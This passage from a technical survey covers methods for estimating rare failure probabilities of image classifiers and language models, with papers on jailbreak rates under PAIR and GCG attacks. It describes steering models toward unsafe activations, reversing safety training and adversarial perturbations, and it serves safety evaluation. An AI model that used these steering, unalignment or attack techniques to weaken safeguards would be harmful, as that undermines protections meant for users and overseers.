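| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.016 | 1,900 | 0.0039 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 1,900 | not tested |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.0093 | 2,800 | 0.55 |
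| Qwen3-14B | 0.0039 | 2,800 | 0.0033 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.0013 | 2,800 | 0.0067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00034 | 3,700 | not tested |

Eshra and colleagues advertise results from as few as 200 evaluations, but the 200-evaluation results all come from plain Monte Carlo on common failures. They make up 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, counting both kinds of failure. In many of the other tests, splitting does little to reduce the number of samples needed. For GPT-OSS-20B, 1,900 plain samples would contain about 35 failures and give a relative error of about 17%. Splitting matters more for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where 3,700 plain samples would contain about one failure.

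The estimates depend strongly on the prompts, including their length. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, switching from Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings to Nemotron's own raises p almost 60-fold. For Qwen3-14B, p falls from 0.010 with 20-token prompts to 0.00086 with 80-token prompts. Eshra and colleagues say the values are "controlled reference measures" and not estimates of how often deployed models fail. They are best used to compare models on the same prompts.

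Small differences between the estimates may be noise. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimated probability of a response of at least 100,000 tokens is 0.015, higher than the 0.0093 for at least 20,000. The true probability can't be higher, since every response of at least 100,000 tokens also has at least 20,000. The estimates for Qwen3-14B have the same problem, with 0.0076 at 32,768 tokens and 0.0039 at 20,000. Unless the random rotations changed between runs, at least one estimate in each pair is substantially wrong. Such errors aren't surprising, because each survivor produces only nine new particles through successive moves, so the particles are likely to resemble each other.

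Eshra and colleagues compared the average of five runs with plain Monte Carlo in four settings, and each average fell within the Monte Carlo 95% confidence interval. They make no claim about accuracy for failures much rarer than the ones in those settings. They acknowledge that their program doesn't correct for ties, which arise when different vectors give the same prompt or different responses have the same length. One run on Qwen3-14B stayed at a threshold of 275 tokens for two levels in a row, and they report no estimate for it.

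The two commercial models chose their tokens partly at random, so p accounts for randomness in both the prompt and the response. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole limit, so the user would have seen no text.

### Learning the score from labeled failures

Response length can be used directly as a score, but many failures have no comparable measure. A jailbreak attempt, for example, either gets past a model's safeguards or doesn't. Wang and colleagues designed SCARCE to learn a score from labeled examples. An encoder turns each input into a vector, and a simple geometric rule measures how close the vector is to known failures. One such rule uses the vector's position along the line from the average normal example to the average failure.

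The first test of SCARCE used 100 images of handwritten digits, with a reference failure probability for each estimated from a million noisy copies. The reference average was 0.00403. The five best scores gave averages between 0.00402 and 0.00403, while ordinary subset simulation gave 0.0096. SCARCE's average error per image was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of subset simulation.

That ratio is stronger evidence about the baseline than about rare failures. Wang and colleagues attribute the baseline's error to a badly chosen threshold that made it overcount failures. A failure probability of 0.4% is also high enough for plain Monte Carlo to estimate with a 10% relative error from about 25,000 samples.

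Wang and colleagues estimate how often a population of users would jailbreak Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A second model attacks it using a method called PAIR, rewriting the prompt over up to 20 turns. A response counts as a jailbreak if a third model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, assigns it a probability above 0.8 of being unsafe. The learned score uses vectors from inside this third model.

The score doesn't separate jailbreaks perfectly, so SCARCE estimates the probability of a high-scoring region and then corrects it:

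P(jailbreak) = P(region) × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of the region that consists of jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that fall in the region. Suppose the region has a probability of 6.25 × 10⁻⁵, a precision of 80% and a recall of 25%. The corrected estimate is 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.8/0.25, or 2 × 10⁻⁴.

With the best score, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. However, the reference values came from a limited set of conversations and had an uncertainty of about 28%, so this doesn't show that SCARCE is accurate to 2.6%. The correction also has to match the attack. On jailbreaks in the style of a different attack, GCG, the error was about 42% with the old correction and 2.9% after Wang and colleagues recalculated the correction from new labeled data.

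A more basic problem is that the rarity comes from an assumption. Wang and colleagues assume that a share η of users are attackers and multiply the attackers' success rate by η. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, so η = 0.001 makes jailbreaks look as rare as 5 × 10⁻⁵. The success rate itself is easy to measure, since plain Monte Carlo needs only about 1,900 attacks to estimate a rate of 5% with 10% relative error. The labeled data used for the correction could supply many of those attacks, so it isn't clear what splitting adds here.

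In their model of the population, Wang and colleagues also assume that ordinary users contribute almost no unsafe responses. If one ordinary request in 10,000 led to an unsafe response, ordinary users would add about 10⁻⁴ to the overall rate, as much as the attackers would at a success rate of 10%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model is a scaling rule and does not describe how users behave.

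SCARCE's guarantee holds even if the tester stops the run early. In one passage, Wang and colleagues call the reported probability "a statistically valid upper bound", but the guarantee limits only overestimates, so it gives no upper bound on p. The proof assumes that the estimated share at each level is not too high on average, and even a program that always returned zero would satisfy this assumption.

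### Comparing the methods

| | What is random | Access needed | Was the truth known? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (ITGIS and MHIS) | Independent tokens | Gradients and token probabilities | Yes, down to about 10⁻⁹ | The search finds the prompts that matter |
| GA-AMLS | Activations that stand in for prompts | Activations and the last layer | Yes, down to about 10⁻⁹ | The fitted distribution has the right tails |
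| RARETRAP | A normal vector that determines 40 tokens | Responses only | Only in four comparisons with plain Monte Carlo | A few correlated moves explore the failures |
| SCARCE, on jailbreaks | Attack conversations, scaled by η | Labeled failures and the judge's activations | Only a noisy reference | The correction and η fit the real users |

The two methods with reliable reference values were tested only on single tokens, in models with at most four layers. RARETRAP and SCARCE handle full responses from much larger models, but mostly where failures are common enough to estimate with plain Monte Carlo. None of these published results shows that splitting gives an accurate failure probability near 10⁻⁶ for a large language model on realistic prompts.

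RARETRAP is the most practical of these methods for a tester who can only send prompts and read responses, and it returns failing prompts that anyone can retry. Because its vectors are normally distributed, the tester can plant a failure of known probability, as described earlier, and check whether the run finds it. GA-AMLS better suits a developer who has the weights and wants to study a single output token that no search over prompts can trigger. It would help to try several fitted distributions, because a large change in the estimate would show that the result depends on the assumed tails.

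## Language models: failures over random responses

A language model usually picks each token at random, using the probabilities it has calculated, so the same prompt can produce different responses. For a fixed prompt, the failure probability p is the probability that a random response is a failure.

Testing one response per prompt can easily miss such failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token. With 10,000 random responses per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

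### Copying partial responses

Splitting suits this problem better than it suits images. Unlike copies of a noisy image, two copies of a half-written response diverge on their own once the model picks different tokens. Each continuation is an exact sample from the model's distribution given the text so far, so the tester needs no Markov chain moves. Copying also takes little computation, because the copies can share the internal state the model has stored for that text. *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* uses this sharing in a related method for solving mathematics problems.

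Suppose a model that writes children's stories ends one story in a million with a violent threat. In the first third, 1% of stories turn dark. In the second third, 1% of the dark stories turn menacing, and 1% of the menacing ones end with the threat. The tester starts 1,200 stories, each with a weight of 1/1,200, and pauses them one third and two thirds of the way through. At each pause, the tester sorts the stories into groups and copies or drops stories until all the groups are the same size. Each group keeps its total weight, divided equally among its stories. The table shows the expected numbers.

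| Pause | Group | Stories before | Total weight | Stories after | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dark | 12 | 0.01 | 600 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | Ordinary | 1,188 | 0.99 | 600 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | Menacing | 6 | 0.0001 | 400 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | Dark | 594 | 0.0099 | 400 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | Ordinary | 600 | 0.99 | 400 | 0.0025 |

About four of the 400 menacing stories end with the threat, and their weights add up to 4 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻⁶. The model has generated only as much text as 1,200 complete stories. If all the stories in a group are equally likely to end with the threat, the relative error is about 71%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about two million stories to match that error.

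The weights keep the estimate correct on average however the tester chooses the groups, but the estimate from a single run can still be far off. Suppose one ordinary story in a million also ends with a sudden threat, so p is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Only about one run in 2,500 will contain such a story. Its weight of 0.0025 makes that run's estimate more than 1,000 times too high. The other runs average half the true value. This pattern is the "apparent bias" described earlier.

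### Weighted ensemble sampling

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the procedure in this example, which Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced in 1996 for simulating how proteins bind to each other. It needs no second model and no training. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but a bad grouping increases the variance. When the number of responses is large, each pause adds an amount proportional to

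Σ (π²/α)(U + V), summed over the groups,

where π is the probability that a response falls in the group and α is the share of the copies that the group receives. V is the variance, within the group, of the probability of eventual failure. U measures how much that probability will change, on average, before the next pause. A good grouping therefore puts together partial responses that are about equally likely to fail. The formula also shows the risk of giving few copies to a very common group, as with the ordinary stories above.

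Nobody knows how likely a partial response is to fail, so the tester needs a substitute for that probability. The automatic judge that scores finished responses can also score partial ones, but its early scores contain little information because the first few words of a response rarely show how it will end. At the early pauses, Liu and colleagues therefore use a standard clustering algorithm to group responses with similar internal activations in the model. At later pauses, they group responses by the judge's score.

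### Learning a forecast of failure

Another approach is to train a forecast. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, call it a twist function, ψ. For rare failures, it estimates the probability that a response with a given beginning will end in failure. The program uses it to decide which partial responses to copy and which tokens to pick. It picks each token with probability proportional to

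(the model's probability for the token) × ψ(the text including that token),

and adjusts the response's weight to correct for the change.

Suppose the original model picks "smiled" as the next word with probability 0.9 and "snarled" with probability 0.1, and the story then fails with probability 10⁻⁶ after "smiled" and 10⁻⁴ after "snarled". The program picks each word in proportion to the product of its two probabilities, which is 9 × 10⁻⁷ for "smiled" and 10⁻⁵ for "snarled", so it picks "snarled" 92% of the time. This is about nine times as often as the original model would, so when the program picks "snarled", it multiplies the story's weight by about 0.11 to compensate.

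A perfect twist would remove all error, like Kahn and Mann's perfectly loaded dice, but calculating it is at least as hard as calculating p, because its value before the first token is p. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that even GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses.

Learning a twist poses a different problem because it requires examples of failure, which the tester lacks. Kim, Nam and Lee also found, in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025), that learning becomes difficult when the original model rarely produces the desired outputs. Intermediate levels can help. The tester can train a twist on mild failures found in ordinary samples, use it to produce worse ones, and train the next twist on those. Zixuan Liu, Fangzheng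 Wu, Brian Summa and Zizhan Zheng combined levels with twists in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (August 2026). Their later work compares weighted ensemble sampling with the 2024 twist method but not with this multilevel version.

### How weighted ensemble and twists compared

In the main comparison, a model with 33 million parameters continued a children's story, and a continuation counted as a failure if a classifier scored it as highly toxic. Each run used 14,336 responses. The reference value of p, estimated from about a million plain samples, was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵.

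| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that returned zero | Saving over plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo (calculated) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% | 1 |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then judge | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, judge only | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6% | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 91% | 0.18 |
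| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% | 0.47 |

The last column is the variance of plain Monte Carlo divided by the method's variance, so a value below 1 means the method did worse than plain sampling. Liu and colleagues don't give this ratio for twisted sequential Monte Carlo, but it follows from the standard deviation they report.

The best version of weighted ensemble sampling almost eliminated estimates of zero but only halved the variance. A single run was still typically wrong by about 160%. Another version, which used activations from a different layer, had a saving of 1.01, which is practically nothing. Liu and colleagues emphasize that the best version's average was within 4% of the reference, but such close agreement is partly luck. The reference comes from a million plain samples, which contain only about 13 failures at this probability, so it is uncertain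 by about 28%.

They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on StrongREJECT requests, with 1,024 responses per run and five runs per method. For a request about illegal goods, p was about 0.0025. The weighted ensemble estimates averaged 0.0031, with roughly a fifth of the variance of plain Monte Carlo, while twisted sequential Monte Carlo estimated zero in all five runs. For the disinformation and harassment requests, where p was about 0.03 to 0.04, the weighted ensemble estimates varied at least as much as plain Monte Carlo estimates would.

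The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the run. For another story, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference p from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and recalculated the estimates from the existing samples. Versions of weighted ensemble sampling that used activations stayed within about 2% of the new reference, while twisted sequential Monte Carlo was 61% too low. Its twist had concentrated the samples on failures under the old definition, so milder failures were underrepresented.

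### Importance sampling from a less safe model

A tester can also use importance sampling, drawing responses from a version of the model that fails more often. The tester then weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that fails more often.

Angell and colleagues make the less safe version by steering. They calculate the difference between the model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model generates text. To keep the weights stable, they can mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original model after a certain number of tokens. After the switch, both models give the same probabilities, so the weight stops changing. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests and use the tuned settings for all of them.

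They ran five models on the 313 requests, and the estimates matched plain Monte Carlo with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, they could estimate values of p around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. But the reference values came from 10,000 plain samples per request, which contain only about one failure when p is 10⁻⁴, so the check is weak for probabilities that small. They also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change p by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording can't be used for another.

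In the story test above, this method had a saving of about 0.63 by the same calculation, so it too did worse than plain Monte Carlo. Its efficiency seems to depend heavily on the model and the failure.

Making failures common isn't enough. Yang and colleagues show that with N samples the squared relative error is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is the less safe model's failure rate and χ² measures how much its mix of failures differs from the original's. Suppose the original model fails in two equally common ways. The less safe model fails half the time, but only one in a thousand of its failures is of the second kind. χ² is then about 249, and a 10% error takes about 50,000 samples instead of 100. With 500 samples, 78% of runs never see the second kind and return about half the true p.

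Their method, Iterative Unalignment, adjusts the model's weights by gradient descent. One part of the objective makes failures more likely, and another penalizes departures from the original token probabilities. The penalty increases automatically when a few samples start to dominate the estimate.

Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 Small and on Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters). In most of the tests, a "failure" meant that a particular token appeared within 10 to 50 tokens. This choice allows very precise reference values. The program generates ordinary responses and, at each position, records the probability that the token will appear there for the first time. Their sum is an unbiased estimate of p, even if the token never appears.

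For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, Iterative Unalignment needed on average over 800 times less computation than plain Monte Carlo, including training. With 128 samples from GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for these events were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value. This is the best evidence so far at such low probabilities, but the test was favorable because the training signal, the target token's own probability, was an almost direct measure of the failure. Errors were larger in early experiments with less precise signals.

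Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, get their less safe model by reversing safety training. If M is the model before safety training and N the model after it, they set each token's log-probability to

log p_M + α(log p_M − log p_N) + a constant.

α = −1 gives the safe model and α = 0 gives the original. A positive α goes past the original in the unsafe direction. In their main example, the model has to compare two secret tokens in a way that doesn't leak information through timing, and a failure is an ordinary equality test. Two thousand responses from either model typically contain no failures, but at α = 4.5 there were 124 in 1,024.

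ALE relies mainly on extrapolation rather than reweighting. It uses the token probabilities of the sampled failures to calculate how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α, then extends a straight line back to the safe model. A slope of 2 would give p = 0.12 × e⁻¹¹, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶. A slope 10% lower would triple that estimate. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) had earlier fitted such a line to labeled batches at several values of α. ALE needs only one labeled batch, plus an unlabeled scan to find a suitable α.

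Of 41 estimates for versions of Qwen3-8B, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct measurement, at probabilities down to a few in 100,000. Importance sampling can greatly underestimate the failure probability when the amplified model misses one kind of failure. For one programming task with p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, none of the safe model's failing programs appeared among the amplified failures, and the importance sampling estimate was 77 times too low. The straight line's estimate was 31% too high. When the amplified model wrote nearly all the failing programs, importance sampling was usually more accurate, and in one case the line's estimate was five times too high.

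### A Markov chain over whole responses

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies Markov chain moves to whole responses, using a method from chemistry called transition path sampling. The method makes local changes to an existing response, with a bias toward high scores that is set to several strengths. It then combines all the samples to estimate probabilities under the original model.

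They used a small story-writing model to study stories with unusual readability scores or unusual probabilities. This maps the whole distribution of a score rather than estimating a single p. But the reference values came from plain Monte Carlo, so the rarest part of the distribution is unchecked. Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own token events and found no failures when p was below about 10⁻⁵. They attribute this to the method's local changes, which make it hard to move from one kind of response to a very different one. Splitting has the same difficulty with separate failure regions in images.

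### Choosing a method

| Method | Event | Probabilities checked | Saving over plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble | Toxic story, harmful answer | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.04 | None to about 5 times |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | The same events | The same range | None in the main story test |
| Steering (Angell and colleagues) | Harmful answer | Down to about 10⁻⁴ | 10 to 20 times |
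| Iterative Unalignment | A given token appears | Down to 10⁻⁹ | Over 800 times below 10⁻⁷ |
| ALE | Insecure code | Down to a few × 10⁻⁵ | 87 times in one example, with four labeled batches |
| Transition path sampling | Unusual readability or text probability | As far as plain Monte Carlo reached | No verified figure |

The savings come from different events and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. If p is above about 10⁻³, plain Monte Carlo is usually the best choice.

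A developer who has the model from before and after safety training should probably start with ALE, if that training is what made the failure rare. Steering works better for a large set of prompts, because a single, less safe model can be used for all of them. Iterative Unalignment is the only one of these methods with good evidence for probabilities below 10⁻⁶, but it requires training for each event and a signal that points toward the failure.

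Weighted ensemble sampling makes sense when the tester can't build a suitable less safe model or expects the definition of failure to change. A tester without access to activations can group responses by the judge's score alone, but this did worse than plain sampling in the story test. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo is a better choice when the tester also wants many examples of the failure, since the learned twist can keep generating them. Transition path sampling is suited to studying a whole range of scores.

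### Errors in the judge

These methods estimate how often an automatic judge reports a failure, which may differ from how often the model fails. If the judge catches a share c of the real failures and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless responses, its reported rate is

cp + f(1 − p).

Suppose the true failure probability p is 10⁻⁵, and the judge catches every failure but also flags one harmless response in a thousand. The reported rate is then about 0.001, a hundred times too high, and 99% of the flagged responses are harmless. Drawing more samples makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this error. Once p is below the judge's false alarm rate, the estimate comes mostly from false alarms. A method that searches for high-scoring responses will find the judge's mistakes as readily as real failures.

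The false alarm rate depends on the prompt. A judge may almost never flag a flat refusal, so for some prompts the floor could be far below the judge's average error rate on a benchmark. But to show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 10⁻⁶, people would have to check about three million harmless responses and find no false alarms.

People can instead read a sample of the flagged responses, drawn in proportion to their weights, and multiply the estimate by the share that are real failures. If that share is 1%, they need to label about 9,900 responses to get a relative error of 10%. Failures that the judge misses are harder to correct for. If they have a total probability of 10⁻⁵, people would have to read about 100,000 unflagged responses to find one.

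An exact test avoids most of this problem. Reichherzer and colleagues use a parser or run the generated code, and Yang and colleagues only check whether a token is present. There is no exact test for harmfulness. Angell and colleagues use the StrongREJECT judge, which has only five possible scores from 0 to 1, and count a response as harmful if it scores 0.75 or more. With so few possible scores, splitting can also use only a few levels.

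### Long agent tasks

Yang and colleagues developed their method with AI agents in mind, such as one that might delete a company's database. But the longest outputs they tested were 50 tokens, and ALE's tests used short pieces of code. There is little evidence yet about how well such methods work on tasks in which an agent takes hundreds of actions.

Importance sampling becomes less stable as the number of tokens grows, just as it does with the number of pixels in an image. Suppose the ratio of the two models' probabilities varies by about 5% at each token, independently of the others. This increases the number of samples needed by about 13% over 50 tokens, and by a factor of about 7 × 10¹⁰ over 10,000 tokens. Switching back to the original model early limits this growth, but it only helps if the early tokens largely determine whether the agent fails.

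Weighted ensemble sampling always draws from the original model, so it doesn't have this problem. But copying an agent halfway through a task means copying its files, databases and running programs as well as its text. This is possible in a sandbox that can save and restore its state, but not on a live website. After many rounds of copying, the surviving runs may also descend from only a few early ones. In the mathematics experiments of *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning*, severe loss of variety strongly predicted wrong answers.

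An agent's failure may also have no natural score. Yang and colleagues suggest guiding the search toward a step that the failure requires. For example, if the failure is destroying data with a delete command, the search can favor runs that contain the command. A separate check determines whether the agent had permission and whether the data was actually deleted.

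## What a small failure probability says about an adversary

The estimates so far describe inputs, prompts or responses that occur at random. An adversary chooses the input and needs only one that fails. A tester can use splitting to search for adversarial examples using only the network's scores, and anyone can check a failing input by running the network on it. Finding none is much weaker evidence, because at best it shows that failing inputs have a low probability under the chosen distribution. In high dimensions, failing inputs can have a very low probability and still lie very close to the original image.

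### How close a rare failure can be

Suppose a classifier of color photographs has a linear score and fails once in a million times under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. As in the earlier linear example, the nearest failing image is 4.75σ away. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values (three colors per pixel), so a typical noisy copy is √150,528 × σ, or 388σ, from the original. Nearly all of that noise is in directions that don't affect the score. An adversary who knows the right direction needs a change only 1/82 as large. If σ is 0.1 and every value has the same influence on the score, the adversary can cause a failure by moving 47,000 of the values (31%) by one step each on the usual 256-level scale, which nobody would notice.

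The distance to the nearest failing image grows only slowly as failures become rarer. It is 7.0σ at p = 10⁻¹² and 21σ at p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰. For that image to be as far away as typical noise, p would have to be about 10⁻³²⁶⁹⁰.

The factor of 82 is an instance of the √d rule described earlier, where d is the number of input values. For Gaussian noise and a linear classifier, Franceschi and colleagues prove that the typical noise length exceeds the shortest failing change by a factor between

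√d/√(2 ln(1/p)) and √d/√(1 − √(3p)).

At p = 10⁻⁶ and d = 150,528, these limits are 74 and 388.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compared real networks with the linear prediction. For each test image, the researchers found the noise level σ at which the classifier fails 1% of the time, then used a gradient attack to look for the nearest failing image. For most images, the distance was close to the linear prediction of 2.3σ. The prediction was least accurate for a classifier trained to resist attacks, whose failures were farther away than predicted.

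But the failure rate for one wrong label can be a poor guide to how close other errors are. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda as a miniature poodle. The linear prediction puts the nearest "poodle" at a distance of 0.246 from the original image, and an attack found one at 0.189. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) at 0.024, about 1/1,300 of the distance to a typical noisy copy.

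Without an assumption about the shape of the network's failure region, the failure probability p puts almost no limit on the distance to the nearest failure. Suppose a photograph classifier fails exactly when the noise vector is longer than about 391σ, which happens one time in a million. Every failing image is then at least that far from the original. If the classifier also failed in a microscopic region right next to the original, p would hardly change, but the nearest failure would be almost zero distance away.

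If p is high, failures must be close, at least to the noisy copies. Ford and colleagues show this with the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for a failing region of any shape. It implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within σΦ⁻¹(1 − p) of a failing image, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. Splitting suits this argument because an unbiased run supports a lower limit on p. For an estimate of 10⁻⁶, the earlier lower limit of 5 × 10⁻⁸ means that at least half of the noisy copies lie within 5.3σ of a failure, with 95% confidence. No value of p above zero gives a minimum distance to a failure in the same way.

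Tests show a wide gap between how trained networks handle random noise and how they handle attacks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 networks. The table shows three versions of the ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs, tested with uniform L∞ noise of 0.03 and with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Labels kept under noise | Images with p of at most 1% | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
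|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 89.8% | 0% |
| On noisy images | 94.2% | 99.1% | 94.9% | 0% |
| On adversarial examples | 83.8% | 99.6% | 98.0% | 46.3% |

The two noise columns include only images that the network classifies correctly to begin with. After ordinary training, about 90% of these images had a failure probability of at most 1%, yet AutoAttack fooled the network on every one. Training on noisy images cut random failures by more than half but did not protect against the attack.

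### Failures that random noise never reaches

Suppose the digit classifier misreads the 7 whenever every pixel is brighter than in the original, by any amount. Uniform L∞ noise brightens each pixel independently with probability one half, so a noisy copy fails with probability 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶, the same as calculated earlier for a cube half as wide as the noise range. But an adversary can cause this failure just by brightening the whole image slightly.

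This network would correctly pass the digit test of Tit and colleagues, because its p is below the test's limit of 10⁻³⁵. An ordinary change in lighting could also brighten every pixel, so part of the problem is the choice of noise. But a tester can't include every change an adversary might think of.

An adversary can also use failures that have zero probability. If a network fails only when two particular pixels are exactly equal, continuous noise never produces such an image, but an adversary can easily make one. Webb and colleagues suggest that against an effective adversary, the distance to the closest failing input may matter more than how common failures are.

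### What a Lipschitz constant would add

A small enough p could rule out failures if every failing region had a minimum size. A Lipschitz constant provides this minimum. It is a number K such that the scores of any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between them. If an input in the noise range fails with a score of m, every input within m/K of it has a score of at least zero, so it fails too.

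Under L∞ noise, these inputs form a cube. The probability is lowest if the failing input sits in a corner of the noise range, where the part of the cube inside the range is only m/K wide in each dimension. The whole range is 2ε wide, so with n input values

p ≥ (m/(2εK))ⁿ.

If a tester could show that p is below this value, no input in the range could fail with a score of m or more.

For example, suppose the original image scores −8, with K = 160 and ε = 0.1. The Lipschitz constant rules out failures within 8/160 = 0.05 of the original without an estimate of p. Ruling out failures with a score of at least 1 in the rest of the range would require p to be below (1/32)ⁿ.

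| Network | Input values | p must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Digits | 784 | 10⁻¹¹⁸⁰ |
| Photographs | 150,528 | 10⁻²²⁶⁵⁶⁷ |

For five inputs, the required p is high enough that splitting can estimate it, and even plain Monte Carlo could check it on a small network. For digits, an ideal run with ρ = 0.1 would need 1,180 levels, which would take a lot of computation but is not obviously impossible.

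The worse problem is that the score may not lead the particles to the failure. A Lipschitz constant limits how steeply the score rises, but the score can stay at −8 almost everywhere and rise only within 9/160 (about 0.056) of the failing input. If that input is in a corner, the region where the score rises has a probability of about 10⁻⁴³². Until a particle lands there by chance, every particle has the same score and splitting has no advantage over plain Monte Carlo. Even a successful test would not rule out failures with scores between 0 and 1.

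A useful value of K is also hard to find. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that bounds on the constant for a whole network tend to be very loose when the network is expressive. A looser bound means a larger K, which makes the required p even smaller. Calculating the constant around a single input is intractable for general networks.

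### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues get a worst-case guarantee from a probability by replacing the original network with a smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Averaging over the noise limits how quickly the vote can change as the image changes, for any original network.

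If p is the probability that a noisy copy gets any other label, the smoothed classifier's label stays the same for every change shorter than

σΦ⁻¹(1 − p).

The proof looks for the network that an adversary could exploit most. When the adversary shifts the image by a distance r, the center of the noise moves too. Among all networks with the same p at the original image, the failure probability grows fastest for a linear one whose failing region lies straight ahead. After the shift it is

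Φ(r/σ − Φ⁻¹(1 − p)),

which reaches one half, enough to change the vote, only when r equals the radius above. At p = 10⁻⁶ the radius is 4.75σ, the same as the distance to failure in the linear example. A shift of 2σ would change at most 0.3% of the votes.

This guarantee doesn't cover the original network, which may still fail on an image right next to the starting one. A company that wants the guarantee has to deploy the vote, which takes many network calls per image. The network also has to work well on noisy images. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of test images, and Cohen and colleagues could certify 49% against changes of length 0.5. With σ = 1, they could certify some images against changes of length 3, but accuracy fell to 44%.

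The formula also needs a valid upper limit on p. If n noisy copies all get the same label, p is at most 1 − α^(1/n) with confidence 1 − α. The table uses α = 0.001.

| Copies with no failures | Upper limit on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2σ |
| 10⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8σ |
| 10⁶ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.3σ |
| 6.9 × 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 7.0σ |

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph. At that speed, the last row would take about 240 years.

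A splitting run could return an estimate of 10⁻¹² much sooner, but that estimate isn't an upper limit on p, so putting it into the formula doesn't guarantee the resulting radius of 7.0σ. If the run missed a failing region and the true p is 10⁻⁴, the formula guarantees only 3.7σ, and an adversary might change the vote with a perturbation of 4σ. Cohen and colleagues considered the method of Webb and colleagues and decided against it because it "appears to lack formal high-probability guarantees".

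The Last Particle test does have such a guarantee in the ideal case, where its moves produce fresh, independent particles. A pass at p_c = 10⁻¹² would then certify a radius of 7.0σ after a few thousand network calls. A tester can't confirm that condition for a real network, so the radius would be only an estimate.

### Splitting as an attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard attack on image classifiers. It repeatedly moves the image in the direction that increases the network's error fastest, and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted range. Unlike a splitting run, PGD doesn't have to preserve a distribution, so it can move directly toward failure.

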